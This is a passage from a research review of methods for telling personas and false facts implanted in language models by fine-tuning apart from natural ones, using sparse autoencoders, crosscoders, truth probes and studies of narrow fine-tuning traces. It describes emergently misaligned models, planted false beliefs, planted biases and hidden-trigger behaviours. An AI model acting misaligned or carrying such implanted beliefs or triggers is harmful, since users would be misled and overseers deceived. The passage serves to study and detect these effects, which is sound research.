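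Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of pretraining text behind 23 of the features that caused misalignment. The models' pretraining data isn't public, so they used a million web documents from an open corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by each feature's average activation. The top 1,000 documents for a feature often describe villains, domination or coercive control, and many come from fan pages about fictional characters. The sarcasm features are active on documents that cover many subjects but share a mocking tone. The ranking shows what a feature responds to, but not which documents the model learned it from. All four models had also undergone post-training, which may have changed the features.

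The researchers fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. The targeted feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after the researchers reformatted three of the sets as questions and answers. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent about a third of the time. GPT-4o mini then wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, and training on these made Gemma 3 misaligned in 10.4% of its answers and incoherent in 9.6%. Training on questions and answers based on random documents led to only 4.0% misaligned answers, so the content of the documents matters as well as the format.

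The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may bind a persona from pretraining to the role of the assistant, and that synthetic conversations may do this efficiently. Their experiments can't separate the conversational format from the style of machine-written text. Training on text about villains made villain features more active without making the assistant a villain, so if planting a character through documents made its features more active, that wouldn't show that the character is bound to the assistant.

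### Features of the Assistant, assigned personas and story characters

Comparing an implanted character with natural ones also requires knowing how the features of natural characters differ. "Many Are My Names", by Danilov and colleagues, examines these differences in Gemma-3-4B-IT. They collected 42,500 responses in which the model answered as itself, played one of four assigned personas, or wrote a story. At three of the model's 34 layers, they kept only features that were consistently active, differed between these settings and had a clear effect when used for steering. They also rephrased the instructions and discarded many features that depended on the exact wording. This left 108 features at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22.

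The characters become more distinct in the later layers. At layer 9, five features affected tone and two introduced a particular subject, such as teaching or dogs. By layer 22, 36 features affected tone and 42 introduced a subject. Over the same layers, the number of features that the Assistant shared with all four personas fell from 24 to nine. Comparing characters at an early layer could therefore make an implanted character appear to match almost any natural one, because few of the features that distinguish characters have appeared yet.

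The personas keep some of the Assistant's features. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of responses from the Assistant and each persona, including the robot. Even a feature for being Gemma, a language model from Google, was active in 11% to 68% of the personas' responses.

Two features at layer 9 separate speaking in character from speaking as the Assistant. Danilov and colleagues treat them as part of an "immersive simulation mode". One was active in 8% of Assistant responses, but in at least 91% of each persona's responses and all the requested stories. The other was active in 4% of Assistant responses, but in 23% when the user expressed stress.

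Features like these could produce a misleading match. An implanted pirate and a natural janitor might share the immersion features only because neither is the default Assistant. A researcher should therefore look for features that the implanted character shares with similar natural characters but not with dissimilar ones. The researchers found the same overall pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, but the four personas all came from prompts, and no one seems to have mapped the features of a character created by fine-tuning in this way.

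### What an old dictionary can't describe

Both misalignment studies used a fixed dictionary of features. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on the base model, and Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows only which existing features become stronger or weaker. If fine-tuning creates a new direction, the dictionary has no feature for it, so it won't appear in the list of changed features. For example, if the new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the toxic persona feature, the encoder may register it as an increase in that feature, or may not detect it if the increase is too small to activate the feature.

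What the dictionary misses is still measurable. If Δz is the average change in the features' activations between the original and fine-tuned models, the fine-tuning shift s is

s = W_dec Δz + r

The term W_dec Δz is the part the dictionary explains, and the residual r is the average change in reconstruction error. The constant b_dec cancels because it is the same for both models.

Suppose an implanted adviser produces a shift of length 10, so its squared length is 100, and familiar features explain 40% of that. If the explained part and the residual are perpendicular, then

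‖s‖² = ‖W_dec Δz‖² + ‖r‖²

100 = 40 + 60

The explained part has a length of about 6.3 and a cosine of 0.63 with the whole shift. The residual has a length of about 7.7, so 60% of the squared length has no description. The features that increased most might concern bitterness, ambition and formal speech, and a researcher who read only that list would overlook the residual and conclude that the adviser is a familiar type. The two parts may not be perpendicular, in which case the percentages won't add up to 100 and the researcher should report the size of the residual separately.

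A large residual doesn't prove that the character is new. SAEs reconstruct even the original model imperfectly, so part of the residual may be old structure that the dictionary never captured, and another part may be a side effect of training. The researcher needs a baseline from a natural character, such as the shift in the original model when it is prompted to play a similar adviser from pretraining. If the dictionary explains 45% of that shift, then explaining 40% of the implanted adviser's shift is unremarkable. If it explains 85%, fine-tuning has probably added something that the prompt does not.

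Fitting the shift with whatever combination of features works best would also be a mistake. The Llama dictionary that Vetter and colleagues used has about 131,000 features in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so some combination will reproduce almost any vector exactly, including one that fine-tuning created. The share of the shift that the features explain is informative only if the encoder determines which features are used, or if the researcher limits the fit to a few features chosen beforehand.

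This bias doesn't overturn the result on GPT-4o. Subtracting the toxic persona suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, so a direction from the base model controls much of the behaviour that the 44 questions measure. Wang and colleagues also expected the representations to stay similar enough for an ordinary SAE because their fine-tuning was brief. But a designed character's biography, opinions and habits of speech could lie mostly in the residual even if its general attitude is familiar.

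### Dictionaries for two models

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. For each passage, the encoder takes the activations of both models and produces a single list z, but every feature j has two directions, one for each model:

original activation ≈ Σ zⱼ dⱼᴼ + bᴼ

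fine-tuned activation ≈ Σ zⱼ dⱼᶠ + bᶠ

If both models use a feature, its directions in the two models should have similar lengths. If only the fine-tuned model uses it, its direction in the original model should shrink to almost zero. A crosscoder can therefore give a new structure its own feature.

Early crosscoders greatly overcounted the features that were new in a fine-tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. With the original training method, 3,176 features seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also in the base model.

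They traced the errors to the penalty on activity, which in a crosscoder also depends on the lengths of both directions. If a concept is weaker in the base model, training can reduce the penalty by setting its base direction to zero, though this makes the reconstruction slightly worse. The concept then looks new, and the base model's representation of it ends up in the reconstruction error. They call this complete shrinkage.

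The other error, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses different features to represent the same concept in the two models. In some cases, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had directions with a cosine similarity of 1.

To detect both errors, the researchers found the multiple of each supposedly new feature that best fit the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model. They divided the first multiple by the second. A ratio close to 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio close to 1 means both models have it equally. They also replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, a method called BatchTopK. Most of the remaining chat-only features passed the test.

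About 40% of these features are active mainly on the markers that separate turns in a chat. Synthetic documents used to implant characters often begin with a tag, so a crosscoder could similarly find new features that represent the tag rather than the character.

Crosscoders also miss part of the difference between models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues replaced the chat model's activations with the base model's and measured how much of the resulting change in its predictions they could undo. Adding everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference removed 78% of the gap over the first few words of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. Adding only the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activations the crosscoder fails to capture, did slightly better over whole responses, so much of what made the chat model different was still outside the features.

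Even new features that are real may be hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, preliminary work by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on a lot of unrelated text.

Narrow fine-tuning causes the opposite problem, missed features. It changes the activations so little that a standard crosscoder can reconstruct both models well without capturing the difference. *Delta-Crosscoder* reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that the models don't share and trains these to predict the difference between the two models. It found features that control the trained behaviour in all ten model organisms tested, including two with implanted false facts, while an earlier crosscoder design did so in six. Reserving so much of the dictionary for differences could create false discoveries, so the paper also compares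 two identical copies of Llama. On a scale where 0.5 means both models use a feature equally, every feature in the reserved portion scored between 0.492 and 0.506.

Most of the features that Delta-Crosscoder found also work in the original model. For example, adding the main misalignment feature to a model with no harmful training makes it misaligned. The later layers of the original model must already respond to that direction, even though the crosscoder classifies it as specific to fine-tuning.

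No crosscoder can yet distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations, a limitation that Minder, Dumas and colleagues acknowledge. For example, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses an invented persona called Cato. Suppose the original model already has a direction for principled people, and training makes that direction active whenever the name Cato appears. The direction isn't active at the name in the original model, so a crosscoder could list "Cato" as a feature of the trained model alone, even though only the link between the name and the direction is new. Comparing the feature's direction with those in the original model's own dictionary would help to expose this error. A cosine near 1 with an old direction for principled people would mean that training had given an existing representation a new trigger.

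## Testing implanted content with probes trained on natural examples

A probe checks for one property, whereas a dictionary of features lists many changes at once, often without showing which of them matter. Researchers train the probe on material the model learned in pretraining, freeze it, and apply it to material they implanted. If a probe that separates true statements from false ones classifies an implanted falsehood as true, the model represents that falsehood the way it represents ordinary knowledge in that one respect.

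The most developed tests of this kind concern facts, and another concerns preferences. Nobody seems to have run one on a character implanted through documents.

### How the test works

Many probes are logistic regressions:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the activation, and p is the probability that the statement is true. Training sets the direction w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. A simpler version takes w to be the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Persona directions have the same form, so they can also serve as probes, with w · h as the score. In both versions, researchers must keep w fixed when they test the implanted material, because a probe retrained on that material would pick up any difference that separates the items, whether the model already represented it or not.

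The training and test items also have to differ in topic. A probe trained on true and false statements about baking might learn that "350°F" goes with true ones. It would then classify the implanted claim that cakes bake at 450°F as false, whatever the model believes. High accuracy on the training items doesn't rule this out, because activations in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions, and in a space that large some direction will almost always separate 200 statements perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only a test on new topics shows whether the probe has found truth in general. Gilg and colleagues tested their preference probe this way, training it on 13 topics and testing it on a fourteenth. On Gemma, the probe's correlation with the model's actual preferences fell only from 0.87 to 0.83.

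A probe's score depends on a single direction, so two statements can get the same score even if their activations differ in thousands of other dimensions. A probe's failure on implanted content is also hard to interpret. Gilg and colleagues found several perpendicular directions that each track preferences, so the model might represent the property in implanted content along a direction the probe doesn't use.

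### Implanted facts and genuine knowledge

Slocum and colleagues made the most complete comparison of implanted and natural content. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using prompting, model editing and SDF. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective. For model editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes a layer's weights so that the model associates a subject with a different object.

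They trained a truth probe on 200 statements that assigned things to categories, such as the claim that a Colombian airline is a company or that it is a plant. They then tested the probe on multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts, each with the correct answer and the implanted one. A question counted as a success only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the correct one as false.

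Both prompting and SDF reversed the probe's classifications for most facts, though not for the most egregious. In those cases, the model had also come to represent the original fact as false. Model editing did poorly across the study, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

The standard probe alone can't distinguish a belief stored in the weights from one the model takes up because of its instructions. It gave similar readings for prompted facts and facts implanted by SDF, but prompted models often dropped their facts when challenged. When the researchers added a system prompt saying that the model had been fine-tuned on something false, the probe's readings fell more for prompted facts than for SDF facts. The standard probe could likewise give the same score to an implanted Darwin character and a prompted one.

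Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate true from false, with the implanted falsehoods labelled false, and tested it on the one left out. The probe could therefore use any trace that implanted falsehoods share. Because half of the implanted facts were true, it could not succeed just by detecting synthetic training data.

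| Class of false fact | Example | Can the adversarial probe detect facts implanted by SDF? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Trump's April 2025 tariffs were abandoned within days | No, in every case |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Not for three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
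| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Plausible implanted facts thus closely resemble genuine knowledge, while facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world remain distinguishable. The researchers call the facts that the probes failed to detect "linearly indiscriminable" from true ones, which is a little strong because each probe was trained without the fact it was tested on. The result shows that no direction shared with the other implanted falsehoods separated these facts from true ones, but a fact could still be distinguishable in a way specific to it.

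When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the training set, the probe could also use signs of synthetic data, and it detected more of the events from before the cutoff. It still largely failed to detect two of those events and all the events from after the cutoff.

An adversarial probe may detect an implanted fact even when the model believes it. To see what one such probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues compared its direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder and examined the 20 that aligned most strongly, positively or negatively. As expected, some were features for conspiracy theories and false geography. Another was active on impossible hypotheticals, like a snail crawling around the moon, so the model may represent some implanted facts partly as thought experiments. Two others, for what is normal or traditional, pushed the probe towards classifying a statement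 as true. The probe was probably detecting the style of the synthetic documents, which use words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text because they tend to present the false fact as an unexpected discovery. Documents that repeatedly call an implanted character "enigmatic" could affect a probe in a similar way.

A false fact's plausibility can be measured in advance by the probability that the original model gives to the false answer. This probability predicted how well SDF would work, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most of the behavioural tests. The model's own ratings of a fact's plausibility were a weaker predictor.

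In another of their experiments, the researchers put a warning at the top of each document that its contents were false. This did little to stop the model from believing them, except when the facts were egregious. But when they trained the model on chats in which the system prompt told it to pretend that the false facts were true, it did not believe them once that prompt was removed. The researchers suggest that this training changed a part of the model used for role-play and did not affect its ordinary truth-telling. This fits the small shifts in the truth probe that Sturgeon and colleagues found in models fine-tuned to play historical figures. A model may store a character's opinions quite differently depending on whether it learned them as facts or as part of a role.

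### Grafted beliefs and the need for unrelated controls

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) later used similar measures and found a problem with them. It reports that SDF on a finished chat model also makes the model treat unrelated inventions as real, an effect it calls reality drift. The SDF documents described AI models with one of four hidden behaviours, such as promoting animal welfare or promoting themselves, so this work is closer to implanting characters than work on false facts is. However, the probes tested whether the model represents companies, people and other things as existing, not how it represents the behaviours.

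Their remedy is grafting. They train the LoRA adapter on the base model and then add the resulting weight change to the post-trained model:

grafted model = post-trained weights + change learned on the base weights

The documents therefore never alter the post-trained weights directly, and one adapter can serve several later checkpoints.

The researchers trained truth probes on unrelated factual statements, then applied them to statements claiming that something exists. The table gives the percentage-point gap between a probe's average probability for statements about real things and its average for statements about made-up ones.

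| Model | Before training | After ordinary SDF | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0 | 9.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.6 | 11.1 | 20.7 |

On Qwen, most of the loss came from real things, whose average fell from 76% to 60% under ordinary SDF, while the average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. But made-up things gained credibility in Qwen's answers to direct questions. The probability it gave that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55% after ordinary SDF, compared with 25% after grafting.

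An implanted company's score is therefore hard to interpret without controls. In a model where real and invented companies score only ten points apart, a score close to a real company's is also close to an invented one's. Frozen probes can also lose accuracy when the model changes. Probes trained on the original Qwen separated real things from fictional ones with an AUC of 84 (50 is chance, 100 is perfect). Their AUC fell to 65 on the models after ordinary SDF and to 75 after grafting.

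A model can believe implanted content without this damage. Nutter and colleagues also trained a Qwen base model on the documents before its post-training. The finished model's answers put the chance that the implanted things were real at about 95%, but its credence in unrelated made-up things was only five percentage points above a control model's. If an implanted character looks unlike a natural one, that may be because researchers added it after post-training.

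Grafting also worked for emergent misalignment, but only after the researchers increased the adapter's strength. When they trained an adapter on the chat model using bad medical advice, 15.0% of answers were misaligned. With a grafted adapter, 0.13% were misaligned at normal strength and 15.8% at triple strength. Nutter and colleagues infer that the base model already contains what is needed for this misbehaviour. They measured only behaviour here, so the result doesn't show which representations the two versions share.

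### Beliefs placed in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build one model that believes whatever fact appears in a special tag in its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing its fact, and tested the model on new facts. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on the tagged fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time on simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model.

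They used a Jacobian lens instead of a truth probe. The lens translates a middle-layer activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They fitted it on the original model with generic text, then counted how many of its top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words just after a false fact in the tag and 0.007 after a true one. The new model averaged 0.013 after a false fact and 0.010 after a true one. A model given ordinary SDF on one fact averaged 0.006 after that fact and 0.324 after facts implanted in other models.

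The new model no longer flags a tagged falsehood, but that doesn't mean it represents the falsehood as knowledge. Flagging also fell for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from an average of 1.74 falsity words in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. The training seems to have reduced the flagging of falsehoods in general and removed it almost completely inside the tag. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same pattern, so an outdated lens doesn't explain the change.

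The behavioural evidence is also less convincing than the lens results. The new model kept asserting a tagged fact through two rounds of objections in only 47% of conversations, and its lens score for a fact was unrelated to whether it kept asserting that fact. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt, which raised the figure to 55%. As they point out, training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. A probe would likewise become harder to trust if researchers kept adjusting a planted character's documents until the probe gave the result they wanted.

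They confirmed the earlier finding on reality drift with their own models. The separation between real and invented things, where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 in the original model, 0.62 on average in 25 models given ordinary SDF, and 0.84 in the new model.

### A preference probe that works on many characters

A probe can also succeed because it detects something that every character has. For example, the Assistant's preference probe worked on an evil persona too. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven personas and tested it on the other six. In all 42 pairings, the probe trained on one persona predicted the other's preferences better than the first persona's own preferences did.

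The personas therefore probably represent their preferences in partly the same way, at least in Gemma. The abstract listed at ICML 2026 describes the preference representation as "largely shared across personas", while the revised paper says only that some preference information transfers. The more cautious wording fits better because transfer to and from a fine-tuned sadist persona failed on a larger Qwen model.

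One possible explanation is that the probe detects only the content of the task. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which represents the words but has no preferences. On Gemma, the preference probe scored harmless replies above harmful ones, but this ranking reversed under the evil persona. The text probe's ranking did not reverse. On the larger Qwen model, the gap between the preference probe's scores for harmless and harmful replies narrowed but did not reverse.

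Two results count against another explanation, that the probe measures obedience to the persona prompt. The researchers could steer the evil persona into choosing helpful tasks, against its instructions. The probe also transferred to characters that were fine-tuned into Llama and had no persona prompt.

Suppose a researcher implants a villain and finds that the Assistant's preference probe predicts its choices. The probe worked for all the prompted personas, so this result would be about equally likely whether the model had reused a villain from pretraining, reused a hero, or built a new character that relies on the shared machinery. The result would show that the implanted character has preferences of the usual kind, but not which persona, if any, the model had reused. To identify a particular persona, the researcher would need a probe that works on some natural characters and fails on others.

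### A proposal for characters

The following design is a proposal based on the tests above. A researcher would train a probe on characters the model knows from pretraining to separate villains, such as Iago and Dracula, from heroes, such as Atticus Finch and Jane Eyre. With sixty villains and sixty heroes, the researcher could hold out whole genres, for example by training on plays and novels and testing on superhero comics.

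The model would read the same neutral sentences about every character, such as "Iago closed the door and sat down by the window", and the researcher would record the activation at the last word. Only the name changes, so any difference in the activations has to come from what the model associates with the name. The probe's scores could then be rescaled so that held-out heroes average 0 and held-out villains average 1.

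The researcher would next plant three invented characters, each in a separate copy of the model, with documents of the same kind and length:

- a villain, who blackmails colleagues and enjoys their fear
- a hero, who takes risks to protect strangers
- an unusual mix, a poisoner who never lies and gives all the money away.

The mixed character needs two more probes, one for honesty and one for cruelty. The natural characters used to train them should include cruel people who are honest and kind people who lie. Otherwise, both probes would learn the same difference between good and bad people.

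| Planted character | Selection of a known type | Recombination of known traits | Separate structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain | Villain score near 1 | Villain score near 1 | Score like that of an unknown name |
| Hero | Villain score near 0 | Villain score near 0 | Score like that of an unknown name |
| Honest, generous poisoner | Villain score near 1, honesty too low | Villain score in between, honesty and cruelty both high | All scores like those of an unknown name |

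Selection and recombination predict the same scores for the ordinary villain and hero, but different scores for the poisoner. If fine-tuning mainly selects a stock poisoner, the model will probably represent this one as a liar too, since most fictional poisoners deceive people. The villain score alone would not be enough, because a score of 0.5 could mean either that the model represents the character as a mixture of good and bad or that it has no information about the name.

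Three controls would guard against the problems that Nutter and colleagues found. Running the probe on the original model with the planted names would show what the names suggest before fine-tuning. Running it on each fine-tuned model with the held-out natural characters would test whether the probe still works there. Each fine-tuned model should also be tested with invented names that appear in no document, in case training the model on a villain has caused the probe to score every unfamiliar name as villainous.

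A stricter test would copy the adversarial probe and search for a direction that separates planted villains from natural ones. It would require many planted villains, and the model would also have to be trained on synthetic documents about some natural villains. Those documents would serve the same purpose as Slocum and colleagues' implanted true facts. Without them, the probe could succeed just by detecting which names had appeared in machine-written training text.

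### Vocabulary, valence and plausibility

Even if the planted villain scored 1, there would be other explanations to rule out.

The first is vocabulary. Villains' names appear in text near words like "poison" and "threat", and so would the planted villain's. The probe might respond mostly to those associations rather than to character. Detectives are a good check, because Hercule Poirot's name also appears near such words. If the probe scores Poirot as a villain, it is responding to the subject matter. The documents could also include a doctor who treats the poisoner's victims, so that both names appear among the same words. A text-only baseline would help too, because wording alone can be enough to separate categories well. In one of Gilg and colleagues' tests, their text probe separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference probe did.

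Valence, meaning how good or bad something is, would be harder to rule out. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only on choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones, with average scores about 1.9 standard deviations apart on Gemma. When they told the model to be a compulsive liar, the order reversed. A direction that researchers label "villain" could instead represent bad things in general. A probe for villains should give middling scores to earthquakes and diseases, which are bad but not villains. It should also classify a charming villain as a villain, but not a rude, harmless neighbour. Because scores can reverse when the speaker changes, the same neutral narrator should describe every character.

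Plausibility may matter most. The implanted facts that passed the strict test were the ones that conflicted least with what the model already knew. An invented blackmailer would probably pass easily because, like events after the training cutoff, it contradicts nothing in the pretraining text. The honest poisoner is less expected. A researcher could measure how much each character conflicts with pretraining by using the probability that the original model gives to each trait, as Slocum and colleagues did with their facts. If the scores of planted villains move away from those of natural villains as the characters become less probable, then success with a stock blackmailer is weak evidence about an unusual character.

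## Separating the character from the side effects of narrow fine-tuning

A planted character can also differ from a natural one because of how researchers trained it. A model learns its natural personas from text on many subjects, but it usually learns a planted character from documents about one subject in a handful of formats. Training on such data changes the model's activations in some ways that would be much the same whichever character the documents described.

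Cloud and Slocum (2025) point out in *Narrow finetuning is different* that when the data is narrow, most of a model's behaviour doesn't affect the training loss, so nothing discourages odd behaviour elsewhere. If every document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by expecting cakes everywhere, even where the context doesn't call for them. In pretraining, that habit would have raised the loss on nearly every page. Repeated formats can have a similar effect, and a model trained on 10,000 invented interviews may start to favour the interview format. An effect that is the same on every input doesn't average out over neutral text, so all of it ends up in the fine-tuning shift.

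### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum et al., 2025) measured how strong this push is in 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts through SDF, six were emergently misaligned, six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

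The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. For each of the first five tokens, where the models have read almost nothing, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations. They interpreted the resulting vectors with the logit lens and Patchscope. The logit lens passes a vector through the model's output layer, which turns it into a list of likely words. Patchscope inserts the vector at the end of a prompt in which every word appears twice, so the model continues the pattern with a word that fits the vector. They also used the vectors to steer the organisms as they answered unrelated requests.

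Across models and types of organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words at the most informative token were relevant to the training data. The top word for a Gemma model with false beliefs about baking was "Culinary". When the researchers steered the cat-loving model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a cozy cat coffee.

GPT-5 then tried to infer the purpose of each organism's training. With these readings and five prompts to the models, it identified the broad objective for 91% of the organisms. Without the readings, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It identified most of the specific details for 30% of organisms with the readings and 1% without them.

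The readings reveal the subject of the training data better than what the model learned about it. For example, "culinary" suggests that a model was trained on text about baking, but not that it would recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. Training a model to play Darwin would probably leave traces of topics such as barnacles and finches, and these traces would be part of the fine-tuning shift on any text, including text about tax law.

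Low-rank adapters aren't the cause of the traces, because full fine-tuning left slightly stronger ones. The traces also remained readable when the researchers compared the model organism with the base model instead of the chat model, although that difference includes all the effects of chat training. Chat training by itself left little or no readable trace, even though it also gives a model a character, the Assistant. Since chat training uses varied data, this suggests that the strong traces come from narrow data and not from learning a character.

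Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. To test this, they ran the original and fine-tuned models in parallel and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace, and only there, with the original's:

h = P · O(x) + (I − P) · F(x)

Here P projects onto the trace, I leaves a vector unchanged, and O(x) and F(x) are the original and fine-tuned activations. The replacement made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better on ordinary text, as expected if the push helps only with the narrow data. The Gemma model became slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect, so that result is hard to interpret.

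### Diluting the training data

If narrow data causes the trace, adding other text should weaken it. One experiment kept the number of SDF documents at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 web pages. Adding just one page for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With one page per document, GPT-5's average grade never exceeded the grade for naming the rough topic.

The models also believed the implanted facts less. In Llama 3.2 1B, even the smallest amount of web text removed the trace, but it also lowered the belief score. Belief fell much less in Qwen and Gemma. Using fewer documents involved the same trade-off. So if a researcher dilutes a character's documents and the fine-tuning shift shrinks, the side effect may have gone, or the model may just have learned less of the character. Measuring the character's behaviour before and after would help to tell which.

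Mixing unrelated conversations into the harmful-advice training data weakened the trace left by narrow fine-tuning, but the models remained misaligned. Their emergent misalignment was therefore not merely an artefact of narrow data.

The SDF models that Apollo Research trained without web pages probably carry stronger traces than those it trained with them.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found dilution less reliable. They trained 61 organisms by seven methods, adjusting the training so that all the organisms with a given quirk, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, showed it about equally often. They looked for the quirks with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made a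 quirk harder for the oracles to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two. It made little difference in the other four. The logit lens results leaned moderately towards dilution weakening the traces. Dilution may therefore have helped in the earlier study partly by weakening learning, which Szablewski and colleagues controlled for, though the two studies also differ in their organisms and tools.

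The source of the training text mattered more consistently. Organisms that learned the submarine quirk from newly generated data were less readable than those that learned it from existing text, even though they showed the quirk equally often. The researchers also trained a fresh model from a different family to imitate each organism's answers. The oracles identified the quirk in these students 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The researchers suggest this may be because the original training text has an unnatural style, while an organism's answers show the quirk in the organism's usual style. A student could also be trained only on a planted character's answers. If it matched the natural persona better than its teacher did, the style of the documents would be a likely cause of the teacher's mismatch.

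The text used to dilute narrow training data can have side effects of its own. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. In all six comparisons, mixing in chat data made the biased model's step-by-step reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Dilution also had little to remove, because almost none of the words decoded from the undiluted models' activations were relevant to the bias. Narrow training therefore doesn't always leave traces that can be decoded from activations.

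Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones instead:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original + q × fine-tuned

With an adapter, merging is the same as multiplying the adapter's strength by q. One organism with an age bias showed the bias about as often at q = 0.8 as at full strength, while its medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning recovered as q fell. Merging may produce a more realistic organism, but it won't isolate the character, because to a first approximation it shrinks the character and the side effects by the same factor. The cosine with a natural persona therefore hardly changes.

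### When the constant push is the trait

Subtracting every constant push as a side effect could also remove the trait, because a trait can itself be a constant push. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases where fine-tuning teaches a model something that no single training example states. This line of research began with the German-speaking Pangolin, though they didn't test Pangolin itself. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to take the risky option in a series of choices, without labelling which option was risky, then tested whether it described itself as a risk-taker. In others, it had to identify "City 12345" from its distances to other cities, or the function behind a meaningless codename from its inputs and outputs.

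The researchers trained an adapter on a single layer and compared the vectors it added on two passages, one from the training data and one about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet before Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had cosines close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding roughly the same direction everywhere, though in varying amounts and perhaps sometimes with the sign reversed. Replacing the adapter with one fixed vector extracted from its outputs reproduced some of the behaviour, but less reliably. Vectors trained directly for the task did as well as the adapters or better, except on a task with a hidden trigger.

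This account has two limits. In the cities and functions tests, the researchers added the trained vector only at the codename, so the model still needed the name to recall the right content. A character tied to a name probably works the same way, and a constant vector added to all text would not capture that link. The account is also based on single-layer adapters. Adapters on all layers, which are more common, mostly failed the cities and functions tests, so there was no success to explain.

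The hidden-trigger task was meant to test behaviour that depends on context. The model was supposed to act riskily only after a trigger, and then to report that it had one. A vector added at the final token, whether or not the trigger was present, was enough to produce the conditional behaviour on new examples of the training task. This worked because the vector changed what the model attended to, and the trigger was present only some of the time. But the model couldn't report the trigger, and neither could a model with an ordinary adapter, so the experiment doesn't show whether a constant vector is enough for that kind of learning.

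A constant vector can therefore represent a learned trait, so subtracting everything constant from a planted character's shift might remove the character. This risk is especially high for a character bound to the Assistant, because it is supposed to be present in every conversation.

### A shift common to all roles

An exploratory analysis from August 2026 looked for a shift shared across persona vectors. The researchers extracted vectors for 48 to 200 roles from several original models and their emergently misaligned versions, then measured how far each role had moved. A single average shift accounted for most of the movement, compared with about 1% if the roles had moved randomly and independently. Every role moved at least partly in the shared direction.

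The shift shared across roles is at least partly an effect of narrow fine-tuning in general, because roles also shifted together in one of the controls, a narrowly fine-tuned model that stayed aligned and coherent. The shared shift therefore doesn't by itself show that a malicious persona has taken over every role. In the Qwen models, steering against the shift reduced misalignment, so it probably also contains something specific to misalignment. In Llama, steering against it didn't reduce misalignment, and the shift pointed in a different direction from the contrast between misaligned and aligned answers.

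The sample was small, with three to five organisms per model family, and only the Qwen family had enough for a significance test. The role vectors also came from answers that each model wrote itself, so a general change in writing style could have shifted all of them.

If the common shift holds up, it offers a simple correction. Let a and b be the original model's vectors for a pirate and a janitor, and let g be the shift that fine-tuning adds to both. Then

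(a + g) − (b + g) = a − b

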